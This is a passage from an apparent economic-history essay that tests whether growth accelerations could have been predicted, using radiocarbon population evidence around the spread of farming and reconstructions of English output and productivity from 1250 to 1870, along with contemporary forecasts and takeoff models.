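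Assuming that shocks persist would have improved forecasts after 1820, but not enough. A forecaster who took the previous period's growth rate and raised it according to a scale effect of 0.55 would have predicted growth of about 0.7% a year for 1820–1870 and 1.2% for 1870–1913, even with the correct figures for later output. The actual rates were 0.84% and 2.1%. One long lucky spell therefore can't by itself explain the three high results in Roodman's test, because growth kept rising faster than the size of the economy implied.

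## The spread of farming: did growth rates change?

Roodman's test couldn't show whether growth departed from its earlier trend when people began to farm. Farming is the only other change that might rival industrialization and for which any data exist. If growth didn't speed up with farming, Hanson's series of growth modes has only one known transition in human history, and nobody can estimate a regular pattern from one case.

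World population totals are little help, since the early ones are mostly guesses. Some also rest on assumptions that produce acceleration. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, noted that Deevey had assumed people occupied ever more land over the past million years and lived on it ever more densely. Archaeologists have instead tried to measure growth from the ages of the things people left behind.

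### Radiocarbon dates as a measure of population

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. After they die, it decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, bone or seeds from how much remains. The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into a range of calendar dates, with a probability for each. Adding up these probabilities for thousands of finds gives a summed probability distribution, a curve that is higher for periods with more datable material. *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates* explains that this curve should follow population because more people leave more organic waste from cooking, cleaning and farming. The curve can show relative changes in population, such as a doubling, but not the number of people.

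Several biases can distort population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. Old material rots or washes away, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast. Archaeologists also study some places and periods much more than others, and calibration can add false peaks and dips. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024), a global study, analysed only eight of 17 world regions, mainly because their dates seemed least biased. It left out southern Asia, for example, which had many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after.

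Changes in how people live cause the most serious bias in the study of farming. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a foraging one, but the usual method weights both equally.

### Similar growth among foragers and farmers

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. After correcting for lost material, Zahid and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago. Population grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Without the correction, the rate was only 0.053%. They compared this growth with published radiocarbon estimates for Australia, for North America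 as a whole, and for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. All the rates were close to 0.04%. They concluded that farming had not raised long-run growth, and suggested that the global climate or human biology had regulated it.

If they are right, farming is a weak example of a new growth mode. In one of Hanson's models, farming sped up growth about 240-fold, to a doubling every 909 years. But foragers who doubled every 1,700 years were already growing about half as fast as Hanson's farmers. Most of the speed-up would have come before farming, perhaps when the last ice age ended and the climate became warmer and steadier.

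The result doesn't favour continuous acceleration either. At 0.041% a year, the population of Wyoming and Colorado would have grown almost 18-fold in 7,000 years. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, that increase should have raised the growth rate nearly fivefold, but the population curve is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, which means the rate stayed roughly constant. But the region was not isolated, so its own population may be the wrong measure of how many inventors it could learn from. Zahid and colleagues didn't fit a hyperbolic curve for comparison.

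The fitted rate also depends on the period they chose. They left out the years between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, when the Wyoming and Colorado curve levels off and then falls. Some of the earlier growth may also reflect people settling land that had been nearly empty. As a check, they calculated a rate of 0.043% from the world totals in an earlier version of HYDE. Those totals don't depend on radiocarbon, but their compilers gave them an error of 100%, so the agreement is weak support.

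Differences in settlement size could change the comparison between foragers and farmers. If each European farming site held four times as many people as the foraging site it replaced, a curve that weights all sites equally would not show that fourfold rise in population. Spread over 4,000 years, the rise would add about 0.035% a year to growth, nearly doubling the measured rate.

### What a growth rate of 0.04% measures

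Zahid and colleagues calculated that a forager population with the survival rates of modern foragers would need 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year. With 4.15 births, growth would double to 0.08%. They inferred that something must have kept births and deaths closely matched for thousands of years.

In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) doubted that anyone can infer births from such long averages. Four of the five recent foraging groups they examined grew by 1.4% to 2% a year. Early modern tax records imply that the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland grew by 1% to 3% a year in good periods, then suffered crashes linked to war and hunger. Even at 1% a year, 100 people would become a billion in about 1,600 years, so such growth can't have lasted.

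Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal these ups and downs by drawing 5,000 artificial dates from a simulated population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. The resulting curve followed the long-term average but did not show the swings. A rate of 0.04% therefore probably measures how fast the land's capacity to support people was growing.

Population growth may be the right measure for comparing growth modes, because in a Malthusian economy better technology lets the same land support more people. But Tallavaara and Jørgensen argued that the number of foragers the land can support depends on how productive the environment is. Forager and farming populations could therefore have grown at the same rate, the foragers because the climate improved and the farmers because their methods did.

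### Booms after farming arrived

Evidence from cemeteries suggests that farming did change population growth, at least for a time. A growing population has many children relative to older people, so the young make up a larger share of the dead. Researchers usually compare the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 with the number aged five and over. In data from 200 cemeteries, Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that fertility rose abruptly when foragers became farmers. *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* (2011) attributes the rise to changes in how much energy mothers took in and used. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, fertility in the Levant rose from an estimated 4.5 births per woman to 10.

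Archaeologists call this change the Neolithic demographic transition, after the period of the first farmers. According to the theory described in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, cereals and settled life raised fertility, and population grew by 1% to 2% a year. Disease, poorer diets and harder work then raised the death rate until growth stopped.

Downey and colleagues tested the theory with 101 European cemeteries and about 8,000 radiocarbon dates. They arranged both by the number of years before or after farming reached each area. The median share of young skeletons rose from 16% before farming to 27% afterwards. The radiocarbon curve followed a similar path, with a correlation of 0.86, which supports using it to measure population. The curve rose by 0.172% a year for 420 years and then fell by 0.024% a year for 840 years.

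These figures can be reconciled with Zahid and colleagues' result. Population doubled during the boom and then fell by about a fifth, so after 1,260 years it was about 1.7 times its original size. Growth therefore averaged 0.041% a year, the same as in Wyoming and Colorado. On this evidence, farming quickly increased the population but did not raise its long-run growth rate. The theory's growth rate of 1% to 2% can't have lasted throughout the boom, since 420 years at 1.5% would have multiplied the population more than 500-fold.

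Some local estimates are much higher but very uncertain. Blagojević, Porčić and Stefanović (2024), in *Addressing the Intensity of Changes in the Prehistoric Population Dynamics*, estimated that Serbia's population grew 3.2% a year for about 125 years after 6250 BC, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 5.9%. They started by assuming that any rate from 0.01% to 6% was equally likely. Their estimate is near the middle of that range and the interval covers most of it, so the 13 dates they used added little information. They also thought this first boom might have been caused by migration, which raises a region's population but not the world's.

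Similar booms followed the first farmers in much of Europe. Science News' *Ancient farming populations went boom, then bust* reports that the archaeologist Stephen Shennan and colleagues found substantial population rises, falls or both in 10 of 12 regions. Later population trends are less certain. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* uses estimates of population density and finds a continuous increase in central Europe and southern Scandinavia, with the main rise in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, when wheeled vehicles and new ploughing methods appeared. But *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) cites pollen evidence that forests regrew in southern Sweden and Denmark during the same centuries, which suggests that people had abandoned fields there.

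### Regional surges and the world total

Lima and colleagues looked for the date when each region's radiocarbon curve shifted most clearly, and estimated when the rise leading to that shift began.

| Region | Rise begins (years ago) | Main shift (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | 7,200–6,800 | 4,500 |
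| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

World population could appear to grow smoothly even if growth surged in every region, because the surges would have been spread over 8,000 years. If a region with a tenth of the world's people grew at Downey and colleagues' boom rate while everyone else grew by 0.04% a year, world growth would at first rise from 0.04% to only 0.053%. After 420 years, the world total would be about 7% larger than without the boom, a difference far smaller than the errors in estimates of ancient world population.

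Shorter swings in population may have been more closely timed across continents. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds population cycles lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, often in step with one another and with solar activity. If so, climate could have changed growth worldwide without any new technology. But solar activity also affects how much carbon-14 forms in the atmosphere, so imperfect calibration of radiocarbon dates could create matching waves on different continents. Separate evidence from settlements supports the cycle in Europe.

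Within the longer rises, Lima and colleagues identified about 60 waves of growth, which lasted 365 years on average. In most waves, growth first sped up as population increased, then slowed. Foragers had such waves too, and population growth also rose with population during the Industrial Revolution. Lima and colleagues therefore argued that the Industrial Revolution was another instance of a general pattern, with fossil fuels as a new source of energy.

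Their method makes this pattern likely even if population size had no effect on growth. They smoothed the data over 200 years and then selected periods of uninterrupted growth. The growth rate of a smooth curve is zero at the bottom and top of each rise, so it has to speed up and then slow down in between. Even if the waves are real, a forecaster who treated each early acceleration as the start of lasting fast growth would have raised dozens of false alarms.

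### Can the dates distinguish a step from a trend?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel judged that the best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. The radiocarbon graphs often showed isolated spurts, which researchers typically linked to the start of intensive farming in the region. If population doubled about every 2,000 years on average between 10,000 BC and AD 1, it might not have grown any faster over the next 1,500 years. But Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon dates are almost useless for distinguishing a step change in growth from a long acceleration.

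Christiano was more sceptical, and did not expect radiocarbon dates to track changes in growth while people were also changing how they lived and what they made. He had also fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks. He thought that individual simulated histories looked much like the radiocarbon graphs. Two separate exponentials could fit these simulated histories well even though the simulation had no step change in growth.

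Christiano's first objection applies most strongly to the transition from foraging to farming, and less to people who remained foragers, such as those in Wyoming and Colorado. The evidence that forager populations grew by about 0.04% a year after the ice age is therefore better than the evidence that farming populations grew no faster.

### Whether farming had forewarning

In Europe, local population trends would have been almost no help in predicting the arrival of farming. The cemeteries Downey and colleagues studied show no clear growth beforehand, and the radiocarbon dates suggest growth of only about 0.01% a year. This counts against an older theory that growing numbers of foragers forced people to farm.

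Farming spread to Europe from southwest Asia over about 4,000 years, reaching central Europe around 5500 to 5200 BC and Britain and southern Scandinavia more than a thousand years later. Foragers in Britain could have learned from people across the Channel that farming was coming, but they could not have predicted it from their own population numbers.

The Middle East is a better test, because people there had no earlier farmers to copy. Lima and colleagues estimate that population began rising about 12,000 years ago and that farmers spread out of the Levant between 11,000 and 10,000 years ago. Population may therefore have been rising for a thousand years or more before farming spread. Someone who knew this might have expected further growth, but would have had little reason to expect a new way of producing food, because the rise began around when the climate warmed, and foragers elsewhere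 had population surges that didn't lead to farming.

In some places, birth rates might have given a better warning of faster growth than population totals. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* reports that the birth rate, estimated from skeletons, rose slowly from about 1100 BC to AD 500. Population probably grew fastest in the five or six centuries after that. But the rise in the birth rate would not have shown how long fast growth would last, and the birth rate fell sharply after 1300.

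It is also hard to say when the warning would have had to come. Christiano asked whether archaeologists define "intensive agriculture" independently of population or simply date its start to when population began to rise. Garfinkel wasn't sure. If they date it by population, the population curve can't show whether growth sped up before farming intensified or because of it. Radiocarbon curves also usually miss changes lasting less than a century or two, so they would probably not show a speed-up that began only two generations before people started to farm.

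## England from 1250 to 1870: forecasts made at the time and the record since reconstructed

Several well-informed people in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England predicted that the population would take centuries to double and that the supply of land would limit growth. England had no census until 1801, but economists have since reconstructed its output, wages and population back to the thirteenth century. We can therefore also ask whether better figures would have led to better forecasts.

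### Petty and King count the people

In the 1670s William Petty, a physician and surveyor who helped found the Royal Society, argued in *Political Arithmetick* that England's power and wealth had grown over the previous forty years. He pointed to new colonies, drained fens and better use of poor land. He made projections in an essay of 1682, which appears in the collection *Essays on Mankind and Political Arithmetic* (2002).

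Petty estimated London's population by multiplying its yearly burials by 30, assuming that one person in 30 died each year, and got 670,000. London paid about an eleventh of a national tax, so he multiplied that figure by 11 and got 7.4 million for England and Wales. Both figures were too high; modern estimates are about 475,000 for London in 1670 and 5.2 million for England in 1700.

The growth rate was harder to estimate. Some evidence suggested 24 births for every 23 deaths, with one person in 50 dying each year. Other evidence suggested five births for every four deaths, with one in about 30 dying. By Petty's arithmetic, population would double in about 1,200 years on the first set of figures and in 120 on the second. He chose values in between, so that 600 people would gain 1⅔ a year, and divided 600 by 1⅔ to get a doubling time of 360 years. (This ignores compounding. At 0.28% a year,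 population doubles in 250 years.)

London's burials had doubled about every 40 years since 1604. When Petty extended this trend and the one for the whole country to 1842, London had 10.7 million of the country's 10.9 million people, which left almost nobody to grow food. He concluded that London would have to stop growing before then, and that its population would peak at about 5.4 million around 1800. The 1801 census found about a million Londoners. Petty was right that the trend couldn't last, but this kind of limit gives only the latest date at which a trend can end, and London's growth had slowed long before. His forecast for the whole country was much closer, at 9.8 million in 1802 compared with about 9 million in the census. This was luck, because his starting figure was too high and his growth rate too low, and the two errors partly offset each other.

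Petty also constructed a long-run series for world population, in which growth slowed over time. He started with the eight people who left Noah's Ark in the Bible and ended with scholars' estimate of 320 million people alive in 1682. To fit the biblical numbers of Israelites in between, he assumed that population doubled every ten years just after the Flood, every 400 years around the time of King David, and about every thousand years after the birth of Christ. Someone extrapolating from this history would have forecast near-stagnation. Kremer and Roodman later tried to explain a long acceleration, the opposite of what Petty believed had happened.

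He did come close to the idea of a scale effect. He argued that in a very large city one man could make a watch's wheels, another its spring and another its case, and the watch would be better and cheaper. But he used this as an argument for large cities and left it out of his growth rates.

In 1696 Gregory King, a herald who compiled the best population statistics of the period, estimated that England and Wales had 5.5 million people, which is close to modern estimates for that date. He calculated that births exceeded deaths by 20,000 a year in normal times, then subtracted 11,000 for plagues, wars, losses at sea and emigration to the colonies. That left growth of 9,000 a year, or 0.16%. King thought that the population had taken 435 years to double and would probably take another 600 to double again, reaching 11 million around 2300. The censuses counted 10.2 million people in England and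 Wales in 1811 and 12 million in 1821, so the population reached 11 million nearly 500 years earlier than he forecast.

King's error came partly from bad data about the past. He thought England had 2.8 million people in 1300 and had grown slowly and steadily ever since. Modern estimates for the years before the Black Death of 1348 are mostly between 4.5 and 6 million. The population then fell by about half and recovered by about 1630. With the right history, King would have known that it could double in less than two centuries when land was plentiful. He also assumed that plagues would continue, although England's last great outbreak had been in 1665. But even without any of his deductions from growth, he would have forecast growth of only 0.36% a year, with the population doubling around 1890. Even with these corrections, he would have had no reason to expect growth to speed up as much as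 it did.

### Price and the classical economists

Almost a century after King, writers still disagreed about whether the population was growing. It was rising quickly, but around 1780 Richard Price, a minister who also advised insurance societies, argued that it had fallen since the Revolution of 1688. He relied heavily on tax records of houses, which missed many of the poorer ones. His mistake came almost entirely from bad data, and the census of 1801 exposed it.

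Adam Smith was less gloomy, and argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that England produced far more than it had a century earlier. But he also repeated the common belief that Britain's population took at least 500 years to double, when England's was starting to double about every 70 years. He thought a country's soil, climate and position limited how rich it could become, and that wages and profits would both be low once it reached that limit.

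In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that growth was limited because population could double every 25 years if nothing held it back, but food production couldn't keep up. At most, he supposed, Britain might double its food supply in 25 years and then add the same amount every 25 years after that. If it started with enough food for 7 million people, it could feed 35 million after a century. Great Britain had about 37 million people in 1901, though it imported much of their food. Malthus did not expect these people to be much better off than their ancestors.

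In 1817 David Ricardo argued for a similar limit on different grounds. As the population grew, people would have to farm poorer land. Food would cost more to produce, rents would rise, and profits would fall until nobody had much reason to invest. Ricardo allowed that better machines and farming methods could delay this. A few years after he published, growth in British income per person rose to about 1% a year and stayed there.

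Poor data could explain Price's error, but not those of Malthus and Ricardo. By their time the first census had taken place or was close, and population was plainly growing. Their theory described much of English history well, but it failed because land was about to become less important in production.

### Rebuilding English output back to 1270

In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues published a book of annual output estimates from 1270 to 1870, covering England before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. They estimated the output of farming, industry and services separately, combined the three using fixed prices, and divided by population. The medieval evidence includes customs records of wool and cloth exports, and manorial accounts, which record what lords' estates sowed and harvested and what livestock they kept. *British economic growth and the business cycle, 1700–1850* uses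 the same method and checks the result against older estimates for a few benchmark years.

The economic historian Gregory Clark had worked from the income side instead, adding up wages, rents and returns on capital. The two methods should give the same total, because everything produced is income for someone, but their results differ widely. On Clark's figures, people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no richer than people 400 years earlier, although his figures also show slow growth from about 1600. On Broadberry's figures, they were much richer. Someone making a forecast in 1750 would therefore have needed a reconstruction that was correct as well as one that covered a long period.

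### Breaks in the trend of output per person

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, took Broadberry's estimates as reliable, extended them to 1913, and looked for structural breaks. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of output per person, so that the slope of each line is a growth rate, and let the slope change at certain dates:

log output = a + b·t + b₁·(t − T₁) + b₂·(t − T₂) + … + u

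Each bracket is the number of years since a break at date T, and is zero before the break. The growth rate at any time is the sum of the slopes that have taken effect by then, and u is the gap between actual output and the trend.

The model treats the Black Death as a one-off change in level, with breaks at 1348 and 1352 and the same growth rate before and after. The survivors had more land each, and output per person rose by 36% and stayed at the higher level. Harvest failures and other short-lived shocks are captured by the term u. In the fitted equation, about half of such a shock remains after one year and a quarter after four years.

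| Period | Growth of output per person per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

Growth therefore began in the 1660s, about a century before the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. But it fell by two-thirds after 1707 and stayed low for more than a century.

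Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, guided by the history in Broadberry's book, and then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. The result is a reasonable description of the past, but it does not test whether anyone could have detected the breaks as they happened. Crafts and Mills also report a rival analysis that allowed only two breaks and placed them in 1582 and 1853.

The narrow ranges in the table depend on assuming that the trend is exactly straight between breaks. Crafts and Mills also tried a smoothing filter, which lets trend growth change gradually. With this method, the standard error of trend growth was about 0.8 percentage points, and no difference between periods was statistically significant. Taken at face value, this would mean that a forecaster couldn't rule out a reversal even in the nineteenth century. Crafts and Mills rejected this conclusion and preferred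 the straight lines. But the filter's uncertainty may be more realistic for someone living in 1750, who wouldn't have known where the breaks were. It is also largest at the ends of the data, and forecasts are always made from the latest end.

Total output, by contrast, shows no break in the 1660s. It fell slightly in the century after the Black Death, then grew by 0.60% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year from then on. It grew in the sixteenth century mainly because the population did, and in the late seventeenth, when the population stagnated, because output per person rose. Most of the world models in the earlier sections use total output or population. If they had been fitted to total output for England alone, their data would have shown three centuries of steady growth followed by a sudden tripling of the rate.

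### Productivity without the plague

Rising output per person doesn't always mean that technology has improved. It also rises when plague kills half the workers and leaves the land untouched. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to separate the two, using wages and population from 1250 to the 1860s. Their simplest equation is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α · log labour

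Because land is fixed, wages fall as the population grows, and α measures how quickly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α at 0.70 by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death explained almost all of the change. At that value, halving the population should raise wages by about 62% if productivity doesn't change. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 62%.

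Between 1300 and 1630, England's population fell by half and wages rose, then the population recovered and wages fell back almost exactly to where they had started. The return to the same wage at a similar population suggests that productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After 1630, the population grew without pushing wages down as far as the earlier pattern implied, so productivity must have been rising.

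Bouscasse and colleagues used ten-year averages and split productivity into a temporary part and a lasting part to remove the effects of harvests and other passing shocks. In their model, the average growth rate of the lasting part can change twice. They fixed the second change at 1810 and estimated the first from the data, allowing any date from 1550 to 1800. The most likely date was 1600, with a 60% probability that the change came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680.

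Their fuller models add capital, occasional plagues, and a population that grows faster when incomes are higher. The preferred version also lets land become less important after 1760.

| Model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 9) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| With capital and a responsive population | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
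| Land also becomes less important (preferred) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

In all three models, growth starts around 1600, but the size of the later speed-up differs. In the preferred version, the importance of land in production fell by about half between 1760 and 1860, and this change accounts for much of the apparent speed-up in nineteenth-century productivity growth. Steam engines burned coal, while horses, human workers and wood fires all needed land to feed or fuel them.

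Malthus and Ricardo missed this. In the model, population growth eventually stops wages from rising further, and the level at which they stop depends on how important land is to production. If land were as important as it was before industry, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages to four times their level without it. If land were only as important as it had become by 1860, the same productivity growth would raise wages to 19 times that level, even if birth rates had never fallen. Malthus also wrote at a misleading time, because real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 as the population grew fast enough to cancel the gains in productivity.

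The dates of 1600 for productivity and 1663 for output per person are compatible because population growth absorbed much of the gain in productivity in the early seventeenth century. Income per person rose strongly only when the population stopped growing.

Clark also estimated productivity and found it no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. They traced part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which created a false fall of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected the error in 2016. The rest of the disagreement comes from different estimates of wages, rents and returns on capital, and from differences in the weight given to each. Clark found the swings in his series hard to explain, so the newer estimates are probably better.

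Productivity in England may have been growing slowly before 1600, rather than not at all. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, and Bouscasse and colleagues note that their estimates for England can't rule out that rate. The English record clearly shows faster growth after 1600 than before, but not whether growth started from zero or had been speeding up imperceptibly for centuries.

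### A forecast from 1750

Someone in 1750 who had all of these series up to that year could have concluded with some confidence that growth had started. Output per person had risen by about half in the late seventeenth century and had not fallen back, and productivity had been rising for roughly 150 years.

Forecasters in 1750 would have found much less evidence that growth was about to speed up. Output per person was growing only a third as fast as in the decades before 1707, and total output had grown at about the same rate since the fifteenth century. Productivity growth had perhaps risen a little. In the simplest model, it was 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. But these differences are small compared with the errors in the estimates, and the last figure includes the sixty years after 1750.

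A forecast that extended the trends of 1750 would have been good for two generations and then very bad. At 0.27% a year, output per person would have grown by 55% by 1913, but it tripled on the trend that Crafts and Mills fitted. The error is larger and comes sooner for total output, which would have grown 1.8-fold by 1850 at the old rate of 0.60% a year but grew almost fivefold on the fitted trend.

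A forecaster in 1707 could have made the opposite mistake by treating the growth since 1663 as the start of modern growth. Had that rate continued, output per person would have grown 2.6-fold by 1822. It actually rose by little more than a third, so the forecast would have been too optimistic for over a hundred years.

Hanson's growth modes suggest watching a small, fast-growing sector instead of the whole economy, and coal is the obvious candidate. The historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, allow a rough check.

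| Period | Growth in coal use per year |
|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 1.8% |
| 1700–1750 | 1.0% |
| 1750–1800 | 2.1% |
| 1800–1850 | 2.8% |

England's coal use grew more slowly from 1700 to 1750 than it had from 1550 to 1700. A forecaster who looked at the right sector, and had figures that no one then possessed, would therefore have seen a slowdown just before the takeoff. They might still have guessed that England was escaping the limits of its land, because coal already supplied half of all its energy by 1700.

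Neither modern study shows what the best possible forecast in 1750 would have been, because both use later data. Crafts and Mills used data up to 1913 to date the breaks in growth. Bouscasse and colleagues used data up to the 1860s and decided in advance that growth changed in 1810. Both models assume a constant average growth rate between breaks, so a forecaster using either one in 1750 would have predicted no acceleration without a separate reason to expect another break.

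### Growth spurts that faded

One such reason might have been that growth had started at all, since perhaps a country that grows for a century is likely to grow faster later. Other economies had also grown for long periods before 1750, so it is possible to check whether faster growth followed.

Goldstone's *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002) calls such periods "efflorescences", or flowerings. Its examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Republic in its golden age and Qing China. Bouscasse and colleagues add ancient Greece and Rome, the Islamic golden age, and Song China, where cities, iron-making and trade expanded between the tenth and thirteenth centuries. None of these seven went on to sustained modern growth before Britain did. But we can't simply count them as seven false alarms out of seven, because historians give the name to periods they already know ended.

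In *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline* (2015), Fouquet and Broadberry looked for periods of growth in output per person in six European economies, regardless of what happened next, which makes their sample fairer. They found four major episodes before 1700.

| Economy | Period | Rise in output per person | Growth per year | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and northern Italy | 1350–1420 | 40% | 0.5% | Falls of about 20%; over 400 years to regain the old peak |
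| Holland | 1505–1595 | 70% | 0.6% | Growth did not last |
| Sweden | 1600–1650 | 41% | 0.7% | A fall of almost 30% in the early eighteenth century |
| England | 1650–1700 | over 50% | 0.8% | Slow growth, then a speed-up after 1822 |

Fouquet and Broadberry print higher annual rates for Italy and Holland, but the increases and dates they report imply the rates shown here. Portugal also grew in the first half of the eighteenth century, then declined after the Lisbon earthquake of 1755.

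Four of these five spurts faded. A forecaster in 1750 would have known the outcome of only three, in Italy, Holland and Sweden, and all three had ended. A standard rule of thumb for such small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which would have given England's growth about a one-in-five chance of lasting. Adding the other efflorescences would lower the chance to about one in ten, though that list is biased towards failure. These estimates are very rough, and the chance that growth would not only last but also speed up within a century must have been lower.

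The model of Bouscasse and colleagues helps explain why false signals can last so long. They estimate that a doubling of income raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so population took centuries to catch up with better technology. Given the importance of land before industrialization, productivity growth of 3% a decade could double wages in the long run, and wages would take centuries to fall back after productivity stopped growing. England's growth between 1600 and 1750 was well within what such an economy could produce, so it looked like an efflorescence and might have been one.

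There were two possible signs that England was different. The first was that it had avoided large reversals. Its output per person rose after the Black Death and stayed up, whereas Italy lost its gains. This is evidence that England would keep its gains, but not that its growth would speed up, since Holland's gains had not led to faster growth. The second was that after 1700 Britain's population and output per person rose together, which Fouquet and Broadberry regard as the beginning of modern growth there. But Goldstone describes earlier "efflorescences" in which population and living standards both rose for long periods. The British combination was also very new in 1750, since the great rise in population had hardly begun.

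Forecasting looks more feasible for Europe as a whole than for single countries. At almost all times in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, at least one of the six economies was in a growth episode. England also imported Swedish iron and copied Dutch policies. Fouquet and Broadberry see the Industrial Revolution as one phase of a much longer European transformation. Each leader in the table grew faster than the one before, which would happen by chance one time in 24 with four cases. But the periods are approximate, and anyone who extended the pattern past 1700 would have been wrong at once, because British growth then slowed.

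Fouquet and Broadberry also counted how often any of the six economies grew by at least 1.5% a year for four years in a row. This happened in 1% to 2% of years in every century from the fourteenth to the eighteenth, with no upward trend. The share rose to 5% in the nineteenth century and 40% in the twentieth.

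## Theories in which the takeoff builds up before output shows it

In 1750, English output per person was growing slowly, and its recent path gave little reason to expect a speed-up. Some economists have built models in which output looks like this shortly before a takeoff. In these models, the cause of the takeoff grows for a long time, for instance in a technology that nobody uses yet, but output per person stays flat until the cause passes a threshold. If one of these models is right, forecasters would have needed to measure something other than output to predict the takeoff.

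### Factories that don't pay yet

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, which they published in its final form in 2002, gave their economy two ways to produce the same good. Farms need land, while factories need only labour and capital. With K for capital, N for labour, L for land and t for the number of periods, the two kinds of output are

farm output = 1.032^t · K^0.1 · N^0.6 · L^0.3

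factory output = 1.518^t · K^0.4 · N^0.6

In Hansen and Prescott's model, where each period lasts 35 years, total factor productivity rises by about 0.09% a year on farms and 1.2% a year in factories. They chose the farm rate to match the growth of England's population before 1800, and the factory rate to match the growth of income per person in rich countries after the Second World War.

In the farm economy, better methods raise the population but not income per person, so wages and the return on capital stay constant. Anyone who opened a factory would have to pay those same wages and returns, so the cost of running one stays constant while the amount it could produce keeps rising. Eventually its output is worth more than its inputs cost, and people start to build factories.

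A simplified version with no capital shows the timing. Suppose a farm worker's wage buys 100 units of goods and a factory worker would at first produce only about 12.

| Year | What a factory worker could produce | Actual wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 35 | 19 | 100 |
| 70 | 29 | 100 |
| 105 | 43 | 100 |
| 140 | 66 | 100 |
| 175 | 100 | 100 |
| 210 | 152 | 152 |
| 245 | 230 | 230 |

Factory productivity rises eightfold in the first 175 years, but wages stay flat. Total output grows only as fast as the population, at a steady 0.3% a year. Then wages suddenly start to grow by 1.2% a year. In the full model, growth eventually reaches about 2%, because people also build up capital. In Hansen and Prescott's simulated economy, more than 99% of workers and capital move into factories within just three generations.

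Most other statistics would have given no warning either. In the model, population growth rises only after wages do, and the value of land falls relative to output only once factories are running. The useful measure is what a factory could produce compared with what it would cost to run. Someone who had this figure for years 0 and 35 could have extended the trend and put the takeoff in about year 175. But nobody was running a factory yet, so they would have had to rely on prototypes or engineers' guesses.

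Hansen and Prescott proved that the transition is inevitable in their model as long as factory productivity keeps growing, however slowly, but its date depends on the growth rate. If factory methods had improved only as fast as farming, the rise from 12 to 100 would have taken about 2,300 years instead of 175. The model doesn't explain why factory methods improve at a twentieth-century pace while nobody uses them. According to *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009), technology "just happens" in models of this type. Hansen and Prescott added that bad policies could hold factory productivity down and delay the transition, perhaps forever. They thought this might be why England industrialized before China, even though China may have had more useful knowledge.

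### A stagnant state that disappears

In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), Galor and Weil added education to Kremer's loop between population and ideas to try to explain why technology improves. In their model, parents divide their time between having more children and teaching the ones they have. When technology changes slowly, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, so schooling isn't worth the time. When it changes quickly, the parents' methods go out of date, and schooling helps children cope with new ones. Parents therefore choose no schooling until technological progress passes a certain speed.

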